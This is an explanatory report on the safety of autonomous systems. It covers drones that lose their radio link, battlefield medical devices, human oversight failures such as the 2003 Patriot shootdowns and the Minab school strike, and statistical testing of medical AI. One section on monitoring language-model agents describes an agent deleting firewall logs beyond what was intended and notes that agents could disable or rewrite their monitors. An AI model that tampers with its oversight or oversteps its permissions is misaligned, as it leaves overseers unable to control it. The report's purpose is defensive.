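A civilian drone that loses its radio link typically waits or climbs to regain the signal, then flies home and lands. In war, an opponent can jam the link on purpose and exploit what the drone does next. A circling drone is easy to shoot down, and one that flies home may reveal where its crew is hiding. If it navigates by satellite, false signals could also lead it to the wrong place. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had used false signals to bring it down. American officials blamed a malfunction, and people outside the two governments can't be sure which account is true.

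An armed drone may lose its link to the operator partway through an attack. It can then abandon the attack, continue to a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target by itself. Abandoning the attack spares civilians but lets the enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. Continuing carries out the operator's decision, but the operator can no longer call off the strike if a bus pulls up beside the target.

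If a drone looks for a new target after losing its link, it becomes an autonomous weapon just when nobody can supervise it. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications may not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. An army that faces constant jamming has a strong incentive to let its drones do so anyway, so the rule for a lost link may determine how autonomous a weapon is in practice.

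### Care for the wounded on the battlefield

Machines that treat wounded soldiers face both medical and military constraints. Agler lists FDA collaborations with the US Air Force on closed-loop ventilation, with the Army on closed-loop control and with the Office of Naval Research on autonomous critical care. Such machines could let one caregiver look after more patients, but a medic with six casualties cannot take over from six machines at once. A doctor supervising by radio cannot help while the enemy is jamming the link.

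Suppose a machine gives fluid to keep up a bleeding soldier's blood pressure, and the pressure cuff slips while the stretcher is moving. The reading drops, so the machine gives more fluid. Too much fluid dilutes the substances that make blood clot and can restart the bleeding. Agler warns that a device may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it, and here nobody may be watching. Stopping the fluid is no safer, because the soldier may really be bleeding again. A reasonable fallback would be to sound an alarm and switch to a modest preset rate with a cap on the total. A second measurement, such as the pulse, could help the monitor tell a loose cuff from renewed bleeding.

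Supplies also limit the choice of fallback. In a hospital, a ventilator that loses its oxygen reading can reasonably give extra oxygen until someone arrives. In the field, a 400-litre cylinder lasts 40 minutes at 10 litres per minute and 100 minutes at 4 litres per minute. If a soldier is waiting for a helicopter that is 90 minutes away, the higher rate, which would be cautious in a hospital, would leave them without oxygen for the last 50 minutes.

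### Why language-model agents are harder to monitor

Auto GCAS can measure altitude, calculate a flight path and locate the ground on a map. An agent that renews prescriptions has no measurement equivalent to altitude, because its situation includes the conversation so far, the patient's health and the orders it has already sent. Nobody has equations that predict what a patient will do after reading the next message.

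Its unsafe states are also difficult to define. Software can easily recognise an order for a controlled drug, but no sensor measures whether a patient has come away believing that chest pain can wait until Monday. That belief is just as dangerous, and many harmless-looking sentences could produce it. Most monitors for these agents therefore check only commands, as in the experiments with simulated shops and airlines.

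Developers can use a second language model as the monitor, and it may detect bad advice that no written rule covers. But two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. *GURU* describes a comparable problem in nuclear plants, where a software fault in a digital control system is present in every identical copy. The established defence there is a backup with a different design. The agent's own confidence estimates cannot safely replace an independent check, because they become less reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

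A suitable fallback is also hard to find. The insulin app UpDoc has a fixed algorithm for the dose, but few tasks given to language models have a simple controller that could finish them. The fallback is usually to stop and hand over to a person. Blending is rarely possible, because actions such as authorising a prescription are all-or-nothing. Developers can, however, withdraw permissions in stages. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends reducing the authority of learned controllers in physical systems as they approach the limits of the conditions they have been shown to handle. A prescribing agent could similarly lose the power to send orders but continue to draft them for a doctor.

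The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. The learned controllers on the X-62A could only issue flight commands, so they could not alter the software that supervised them. An agent with access to files and passwords might change the monitor's rules, shut it down or delete its records, even without trying to escape supervision. In the cyber-security agencies' example, the agent that deleted firewall logs was only following a request to clean up. The monitor should therefore run on a separate system, with passwords that the agent cannot obtain.

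The monitor also needs information that does not come from the agent. If it reads only the agent's summary that a patient has no new illnesses, it will miss any mistake the agent made in reading the patient's answers. It should read those answers and the pharmacy's records directly. Likewise, the fallback should work without the agent's cooperation. Separate software can cut off the agent's access to the pharmacy and cancel pending orders.

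Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could turn it off. Staff responsible for a language-model agent may need a similar switch for its monitor, but the agent should not be able to operate that switch with any of its tools.

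## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

Many fallbacks end with a person taking over, and officials who defend an autonomous system often point out that a human is watching it. The safety this adds depends on which errors that person can notice. People are good at catching errors when they have facts the machine lacks. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) describes software that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and may recommend extra fluid for a patient whose kidneys have failed. The fluid could kill the patient, but a clinician who knows about the kidneys will probably refuse to give it. People are much worse at catching a mistake that looks like the machine's ordinary output when everything they know about the case comes from the machine.

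### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need some information that does not come from the agent, and enough time to use it. They also need the competence to recognise a bad decision, the authority to overrule it, and a way to intervene that works when they need it. A nurse who sees only an insulin pump's display cannot detect a faulty sensor. A junior doctor may suspect that software has misread a scan but hesitate to contradict a system that senior colleagues chose. A soldier's stop button cannot halt a drone that has lost its radio link.

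A shortage of any one of these can cancel out the rest. Suppose a supervisor has a 90 per cent chance of noticing an error, then a 90 per cent chance of judging it correctly, and then a 50 per cent chance of intervening in time. The chance of stopping the error is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41

Even if training made the noticing and the judging perfect, half of the errors would still get through.

Supervisors' skills also have to keep up with changes in the agent. Clinicians learn where a fixed algorithm tends to go wrong and compensate for it. If the software changes, they may go on checking for its old weaknesses and miss the new ones.

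### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

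The missing reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but it added almost no new evidence, because the computer already counted the lack of a reply when it classified a track. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery could not query it because nobody had loaded the codes.

The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The crew might have identified the aircraft with a wider view of the airspace, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false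 alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in what they took to be self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The system had a human in the loop, which is supposed to be the stronger form of supervision. The crew had the authority to hold fire and needed no special equipment to do so, but they had no good reason to doubt the symbol and could not have found one in a minute.

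On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a commander ordered the launchers readied in case the crew had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so readying them was enough to launch the missiles. Other summaries say that someone approved the launch. If Scharre's version is right, the people in charge thought they could still decide whether to fire when the order to ready the launchers had already led to the launch.

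### Automation bias and skill loss among doctors

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but doctors with far more time also accept wrong advice from machines. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

In a 2025 randomised trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of the doctors could consult sound advice from the language model GPT-4o. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the sound advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

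The trial shows that trained doctors do not reliably filter out bad advice. It does not show that they would have done better without AI, because every doctor had access to some advice and the comparison group's was good. The error rate was also unrealistic. A mistake in every second case gives doctors a chance to become suspicious, which they may not have when only one case in five hundred contains a mistake.

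Experienced supervisors catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss many. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from AI. Readers at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

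Doctors may also lose the skills they need to check the software. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

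Skill loss is a plausible explanation, because doctors who expect the software to highlight a growth may search less actively when it is off. But the study was not randomised, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 in total compared with 795. The detection rate in examinations that used AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the software arrived. Lost skill cannot easily explain that, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably accounts for part of the decline.

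Even a modest loss of skill among supervisors would be a problem for any system that relies on them to take over. They get less practice as the agent performs better, and the cases it hands over are likely to be the difficult ones.

### A design that makes review quicker

A developer can also change what the supervisor has to do. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system called guardrailed-AMIE, which interviews patients but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. One language-model agent asks the questions, and a separate agent checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

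A doctor later reviews all this on a single screen, with the full conversation beside the note. The doctor can edit any part of the note and approve the message, or ask to speak to the patient instead. Nothing reaches the patient until the doctor decides. The doctor does not have to watch the interview live or answer while the patient waits.

In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Guardrailed-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants, and doctors with less than five years of independent practice, when all of them worked under the same restrictions. The decisions after review were also better. Reviewing its cases took less time than doctors had spent on whole consultations in earlier research.

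The comparison put the human groups at a disadvantage, since doctors do not normally take a history by text and then withhold their opinion. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview. The time saving is also less certain than the other results because it relies on a comparison with a different study.

The design gives reviewers most of what the Patriot crew lacked, though it does not ensure that they use it. A doctor who reads only the note will miss anything the agent left out, but reading every conversation in full uses up some of the time saved. One note from the study did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong statement because the reviewer has to think of what should be there. Patients also have to wait for the review, so the design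 suits non-urgent problems, such as a persistent rash, better than urgent ones, such as chest pain.

### Human review in targeting and the Minab strike

Armies divide the work in a similar way, with software proposing targets and people approving them, but the people have much less time for each case. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

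The best-documented recent case is the American missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

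The missiles were almost certainly American. Fragments matched the Tomahawk, which, as Just Security points out, only the United States is known to operate in this war. Reports agree that the target information was years out of date. American databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the entry.

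CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

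Most of the specialists who might have objected to the strike were gone. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, and its headline goes further than the evidence. According to the summary, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Targeting expertise had been declining for much longer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

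The role of AI in the Minab school strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former officials who blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. They said the site was a fixed target, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving ones. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the Asser Institute likewise considers human error the key factor and AI an unlikely primary cause.

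In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software. They said that the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by Palantir, had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

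These accounts can be reconciled. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, the software may have added it to a list of recommended targets, and some staff relied on a check that nobody was making. No report says that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. If he is right, the strike had case-by-case approval, and a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented it.

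The pace of the campaign probably made checking harder. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But checking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. They could have done much of this work before the war began. The lack of a proper check therefore resulted from decisions about staffing and priorities as well as from the pace.

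There is also little evidence so far that AI-assisted targeting makes war safer for civilians overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with the technology in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, but that alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

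### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots use a simple formula to estimate how many agents one person can look after:

agents per person = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If an agent can run for 8 minutes without help and each intervention takes 2 minutes, a supervisor can attend to four other agents before the first one needs help again, so one person can supervise five. If each intervention takes 6 minutes, the same calculation gives 8 ÷ 6 + 1, or about 2.3, so one person can supervise two.

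These figures are upper limits because they leave the supervisor no spare time. Each of the five agents needs 2 minutes of help in every 10-minute cycle, so the supervisor is busy for all 10 minutes. If two agents need help at once, one has to wait.

Agents also tend to need help at the same time. Jamming can cut off every drone in a group at once, and a power cut can affect every ventilator on a ward. If a supervisor needs 2 minutes to help each agent and five fail together, the last one waits 8 minutes. If no agent can safely wait more than 3 minutes, one person can supervise only two, because a third would wait 4 minutes. Hospitals and armies should therefore plan for simultaneous failures, with automatic fallbacks for agents that are waiting for help.

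Making agents more reliable probably helps less than the formula implies. By the formula, one person could supervise 30 agents that each run alone for 58 minutes and then need 2 minutes of help. But a supervisor who has not looked at a patient for an hour has to work out what has happened since, so the intervention will probably take longer than 2 minutes. The formula also assumes that someone can tell when an agent needs help, so it does not cover an agent that does the wrong thing and gives no sign of it.

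### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give each person fewer agents to supervise. With three agents instead of five in the example above, the supervisor is busy for 6 minutes in every 10 and has some time to think. This requires more staff, which removes part of the reason for automating. It also doesn't help when the information is misleading, as it was for the crew that shot down the Tornado while considering a single track.

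People miss more errors when errors are rare, and planting test errors addresses this problem. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for target objects. They missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, which keeps the staff alert and shows how often they miss a weapon. A hospital could insert faulty renewal requests in the same way, provided that separate software cancels any that a reviewer approves. Reviewing a sample of past decisions can also find mistakes, but only after they have taken effect.

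Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones, so the planted errors have to be varied and realistic. Showing fake tracks to an air defence crew in combat would be reckless, but false alarms in training would have given the Patriot crews practice they lacked.

Forced delays give people time to think before they agree. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. They were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who were shown the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it sometimes. Participants also disliked the designs that worked best. A hospital that introduces such a delay should expect busy staff to look for ways around it.

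If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have been saved, but the crew could have been killed if the missile had been real. When a ship's gun has ten seconds to stop a missile, there is no time for a person to approve each shot. At Minab the target was a building that had been there for years, and checking it again would have delayed one of a thousand strikes.

A second review can catch many more errors if it is independent of the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If both rely on the same wrong database entry, the second adds almost nothing, as the repeated reviews of the Minab school showed. The second reviewer needs a different source of information, or at least should reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings,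 so a reviewer could have found it online too.

Software can do some of this work. Since the strike, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), and Palantir has added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers missed. Automatic comparison with public maps is worth having because it costs little to run and isn't subject to fatigue. But some staff reportedly believed before the strike that Maven was already checking for old intelligence, and the new function will give future staff more reason to believe this. Commanders still have to assign someone to resolve each warning before a strike can go ahead, and give that person the power to stop the strike.

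## Testing whether failures are rare enough

If nobody checks each decision, whoever approves the agent in advance needs evidence that its errors will be rare enough to accept. Sometimes that evidence can be a proof, for example that an insulin pump will never exceed its maximum dose. But nobody can prove that an agent will never misread a retinal image or mistake a bus for a tank, so testers have to count how often it makes such errors on realistic cases.

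### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

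p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true failure rate were higher than three divided by the number of trials, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can rule out a death rate above 5 per cent, but not one of 3 per cent.

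Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, testers need about 47,000 cases in total. This is because the chance of seeing at most one failure when λ are expected is e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 4.74. An agent that just met this standard could still make 100 errors a year if it handled a million prescription renewals.

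Only cases in which the failure could happen count towards the total. A screening program can miss a disease only in people who have it, so if a quarter of those tested have the disease, getting 30,000 useful cases requires testing 120,000 people.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because it gives a cautious upper limit rather than a best estimate, and the caution builds up if people add the limits together. For example, if none of ten possible kinds of failure occurs in 30,000 cases, the ten separate limits add up to 1 in 1,000, although the limit for a failure of any kind is still 1 in 10,000.

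### When the count misleads

O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business* specifies that the cases must be independent and have a constant probability of failure. Often, neither condition holds for agents in hospitals and wars.

An insulin pump makes 30,000 dosing decisions in little more than 100 days, but if they all concern one wearer with one sensor, they show very little about anyone else. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of cases, where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ measures how alike a patient's cases are, from 0 to 1:

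effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 patients, 300 decisions each and a ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 decisions provide about as much information as 970 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320.

Test cases may also be easier than real ones, because researchers tend to collect clear images and complete records. If the developer changes the model, the test results come from a version no longer in use. Most of the evidence may still be valid after a small change, but this is hard to show for a language model, because a change meant to improve one behaviour can alter others.

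A measured failure rate is least reliable when the system faces an opponent. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over the scenes in the test, and an enemy who finds out which scene causes the failure can stage it every time.

### Autonomous eye screening

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, was the first diagnostic AI allowed to work without a clinician reading the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training, because people like them would operate the system in practice. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside company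 locked the software beforehand and denied the manufacturer access until the end.

Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and expert readers graded them without seeing the software's results. The readers found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 people with complete results. The software detected 173 of these cases, or 87 per cent, against a target of 85 per cent. It correctly cleared about 91 per cent of the other people, against a target of 82.5 per cent. With so few cases, though, the true detection rate could have been as low as 82 per cent.

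The software also found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. But under the exact version of the rule of three, 16 successes in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 17 per cent.

An almost identical system had detected 97 per cent of cases in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in the trial partly to better reference images, which showed disease that the software's own photographs could not, and partly to inexperienced photographers. The trial's lower figure is more useful to a clinic.

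Later results depend heavily on how clinics use the system. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils and could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. Only 63 per cent of patients got a result, compared with 96 per cent in the American trial, which allowed both. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, while those who did not were over 60. A study that counts only readable images therefore tests the software mostly on younger people with clearer eyes. Among patients with a result, the software rated the disease as more severe than the ophthalmologist did in 41 per cent of cases and as less severe in 5 per cent. Overrating is safer than underrating, but it can fill eye clinics with people who don't need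 to be there.

The largest comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), tested eight systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in London. It did not include IDx-DR, whose maker was among 17 invited companies that did not take part. The systems detected between 84 and 99 per cent of cases that needed referral, and six of the eight passed the 85 per cent standard for human graders in English screening. The system with the highest detection rate also flagged 61 per cent of people with no visible disease, while one that flagged only 4 per cent of them detected 84 per cent of the cases that needed referral.

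The eight systems missed between 0.5 and 4.2 per cent of cases of the most advanced disease, while the human graders who did the first reading missed about 4.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that several systems are at least as good as those graders at finding dangerous disease, especially since using the final human grade as the correct answer favours the humans. But even the lowest miss rate, 0.5 per cent, is 50 times the target of 1 in 10,000.

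Trials run by manufacturers remain much smaller. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a newer system, AEYE-DS, with just over 1,200 patients in total. That is enough patients to estimate how often the system misses ordinary cases, but too few to measure rare errors.

### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

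Software that reports X-rays on its own usually reports only the films it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to people. Its most dangerous error is therefore to report a film as normal when it shows a tumour.

The first results looked very good. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a 2023 Danish study of 1,529 patients, in which the program ChestLink flagged 99.1 per cent of abnormal films, while radiologists had identified 72.3 per cent in their original reports. Radiologists often leave out minor or long-standing changes, which probably explains part of the gap, since the figures for critical abnormalities were much closer, at 99.8 and 93.5 per cent. ChestLink was also very cautious, clearing only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8 per cent of all the examinations according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news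 site.

A program's error rate can look lower when it is calculated over all cases instead of only those the program would handle alone. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), software cleared about 930 films, 20 per cent of those from British hospitals, and 36 of the cleared films were abnormal. That was 0.77 per cent of all the films, but about 4 per cent of those the software would have reported alone. The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant. However, with so few cleared films, the rule of three implies that the software could still miss something serious in up to about 1 of every 300 films it clears.

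The severity of errors matters as well as their number. A 2024 study by Louis Plesner and colleagues covered 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. When the researchers set the software to miss about as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists did, its mistakes were more serious on average than the radiologists' mistakes. Radiologists know why the doctor ordered the X-ray, so they look harder for the dangerous explanation.

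*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from a trial at five NHS hospital sites. The software ran on live cases, but nobody treating the patients saw its output. It again cleared about a fifth of the films. After experts re-read the disputed films, 31 clinically significant misses remained, an estimated 0.05 per cent. If that is a share of all the films, the software made a clinically significant miss in about 1 in 400 of the films it cleared.

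The experts also found 412 errors in the answer key used to mark the software. A language-processing program had extracted those answers from radiologists' reports. As an agent's serious mistakes become rare, errors in the answer key start to outnumber them, and testers have to pay specialists to re-read every case where the agent and the answer key disagree.

Even with perfect reference labels, a test's results depend on what counts as normal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that studies define it differently, and that a film may be normal for an elderly patient with lung disease but not for a healthy young one. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, and a test that scores only the image will count the report as correct even if the patient needed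 the scan. UK rules still require a person to sign each report. In the Singapore pilot described in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, radiologists likewise report every film, including those the software classifies as normal.

### Surgery on animal tissue

Autonomous surgery is at a much earlier stage. In July 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one stage of gallbladder removal by itself on organs taken from dead pigs. It had learned from recordings of people doing the task. One model chose the next step and described it in words, such as an instruction to grip the duct, and a second model turned the words into movements. The robot clipped the duct and the artery and cut each between the clips. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders and corrected some of its own mistakes.

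Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The result shows that a learned controller can complete a long sequence of delicate steps on organs it has not seen before, which earlier surgical robots could rarely do. It is not evidence of safety in living patients, because the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, and cutting the wrong duct in a patient can cause lifelong harm. Another Johns Hopkins robot did operate on living tissue in 2022, when it sewed together the bowels of live pigs, but it had a single, well-defined task and surgeons supervised it.

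### The FDA's proposed benchmarks and clinical confirmation

An eye-screening program gives one of a few answers, which researchers can mark right or wrong, but a language-model agent that interviews patients can say almost anything. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests assessing such devices roughly as medicine assesses doctors, with an examination followed by observation in practice. The examination would use non-clinical benchmarks chosen to suit the device's use and its position on the agency's risk grid.

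| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Sending people to urgent care soon enough, without sending everyone |
| Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and drift in long conversations, without refusing proper requests |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and reasons not to use a drug |
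| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Explanations that patients understand, without coercion or encouraging too much trust |
| Reliability | Consistent answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question |
| Performance across groups | Differences by population, dialect, accent or literacy |
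| Acting through tools | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors and stopping for a person before irreversible steps |

Manufacturers would have to test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, and set the pass marks beforehand. Whoever marks the answers, whether people or another language model, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA also warns that a model may score well on public test questions because it memorised them in training.

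The comparison with doctors helps decide what to test, but a pass would prove less about a language model than about a doctor. Medical schools have long experience of how people who pass their examinations later perform. A language model may answer a specialist's question correctly and then mishandle a simple one that any student would get right. An average score would hide this, so a device that fails to recognise emergencies should fail the whole examination, however well it scores on pharmacology. Lenz also notes that the FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should write the design requirements that would determine the pass marks.

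After the benchmarks, the FDA proposes five ways to confirm a device's performance in clinical settings, ordered by rigour and by how much they expose patients to the device.

Retrospective evaluation runs the device on past patients' data. It can cover many thousands of cases at low cost, but an agent that interviews patients cannot ask past patients follow-up questions. Shadow deployment, the method Storey and colleagues used for X-rays, runs the device on current cases while hiding its output from the people giving care. This tests the device on bad images and odd requests at no risk to patients, but it cannot show whether a doctor would have trusted a wrong answer.

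Standardised patients are trained actors who follow a script, as in Google's study of guardrailed-AMIE. Testers can stage a heart attack as often as they like, but actors behave more consistently than frightened people. In clinician adjudication, experts judge how the device handled real cases. They may disagree, and seeing the device's answer first can sway them. A prospective study follows patients whose care the device affects, sometimes with random assignment. Only this method directly measures whether patients end up better or worse.

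The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study, as Arnold & Porter notes, and it has asked for advice on sample sizes. Skipping one would be hard to justify for an agent that acts alone on something serious, because the other four methods don't show what patients do after the agent has acted. But if a prospective study of 1,000 patients finds no serious harm, it only rules out rates of harm above about 3 in 1,000. Testers therefore need large retrospective and shadow tests to look for rarer errors, and a smaller prospective study to find out what happens to patients.

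### Testing weapons against an opponent

Weapon testers divide their work into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the weapon meets its specification, usually on instrumented ranges under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, with other troops playing the enemy. A seeker that recognises tanks perfectly on a clear range may fail in operational testing because of smoke, because a tired crew enters the wrong search area, or because the enemy has parked its tanks among tractors.

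By the rule of three, thirty live firings without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Ruling out rates above about 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 firings without a failure, which would cost $60 billion if each missile costs $2 million. Testers can collect more data by carrying the seeker under an aircraft's wing and flying it past targets without launching it. This tests recognition many times at little cost, but it doesn't test the final seconds of the attack.

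Simulation can supply millions of runs, which is useful for studying timing and rare combinations of events, but every run shares the same assumptions. If the simulator makes civilian lorries look tidier than real ones, running a million tests instead of a hundred won't reveal the mistake. In a 2020 DARPA contest, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five dogfights to none in a simulator, but it received exact information about the other aircraft's position, which no real sensor provides. Testers therefore use some of their few live firings to check the simulator's predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the simulated successes are little evidence that failures are rare.

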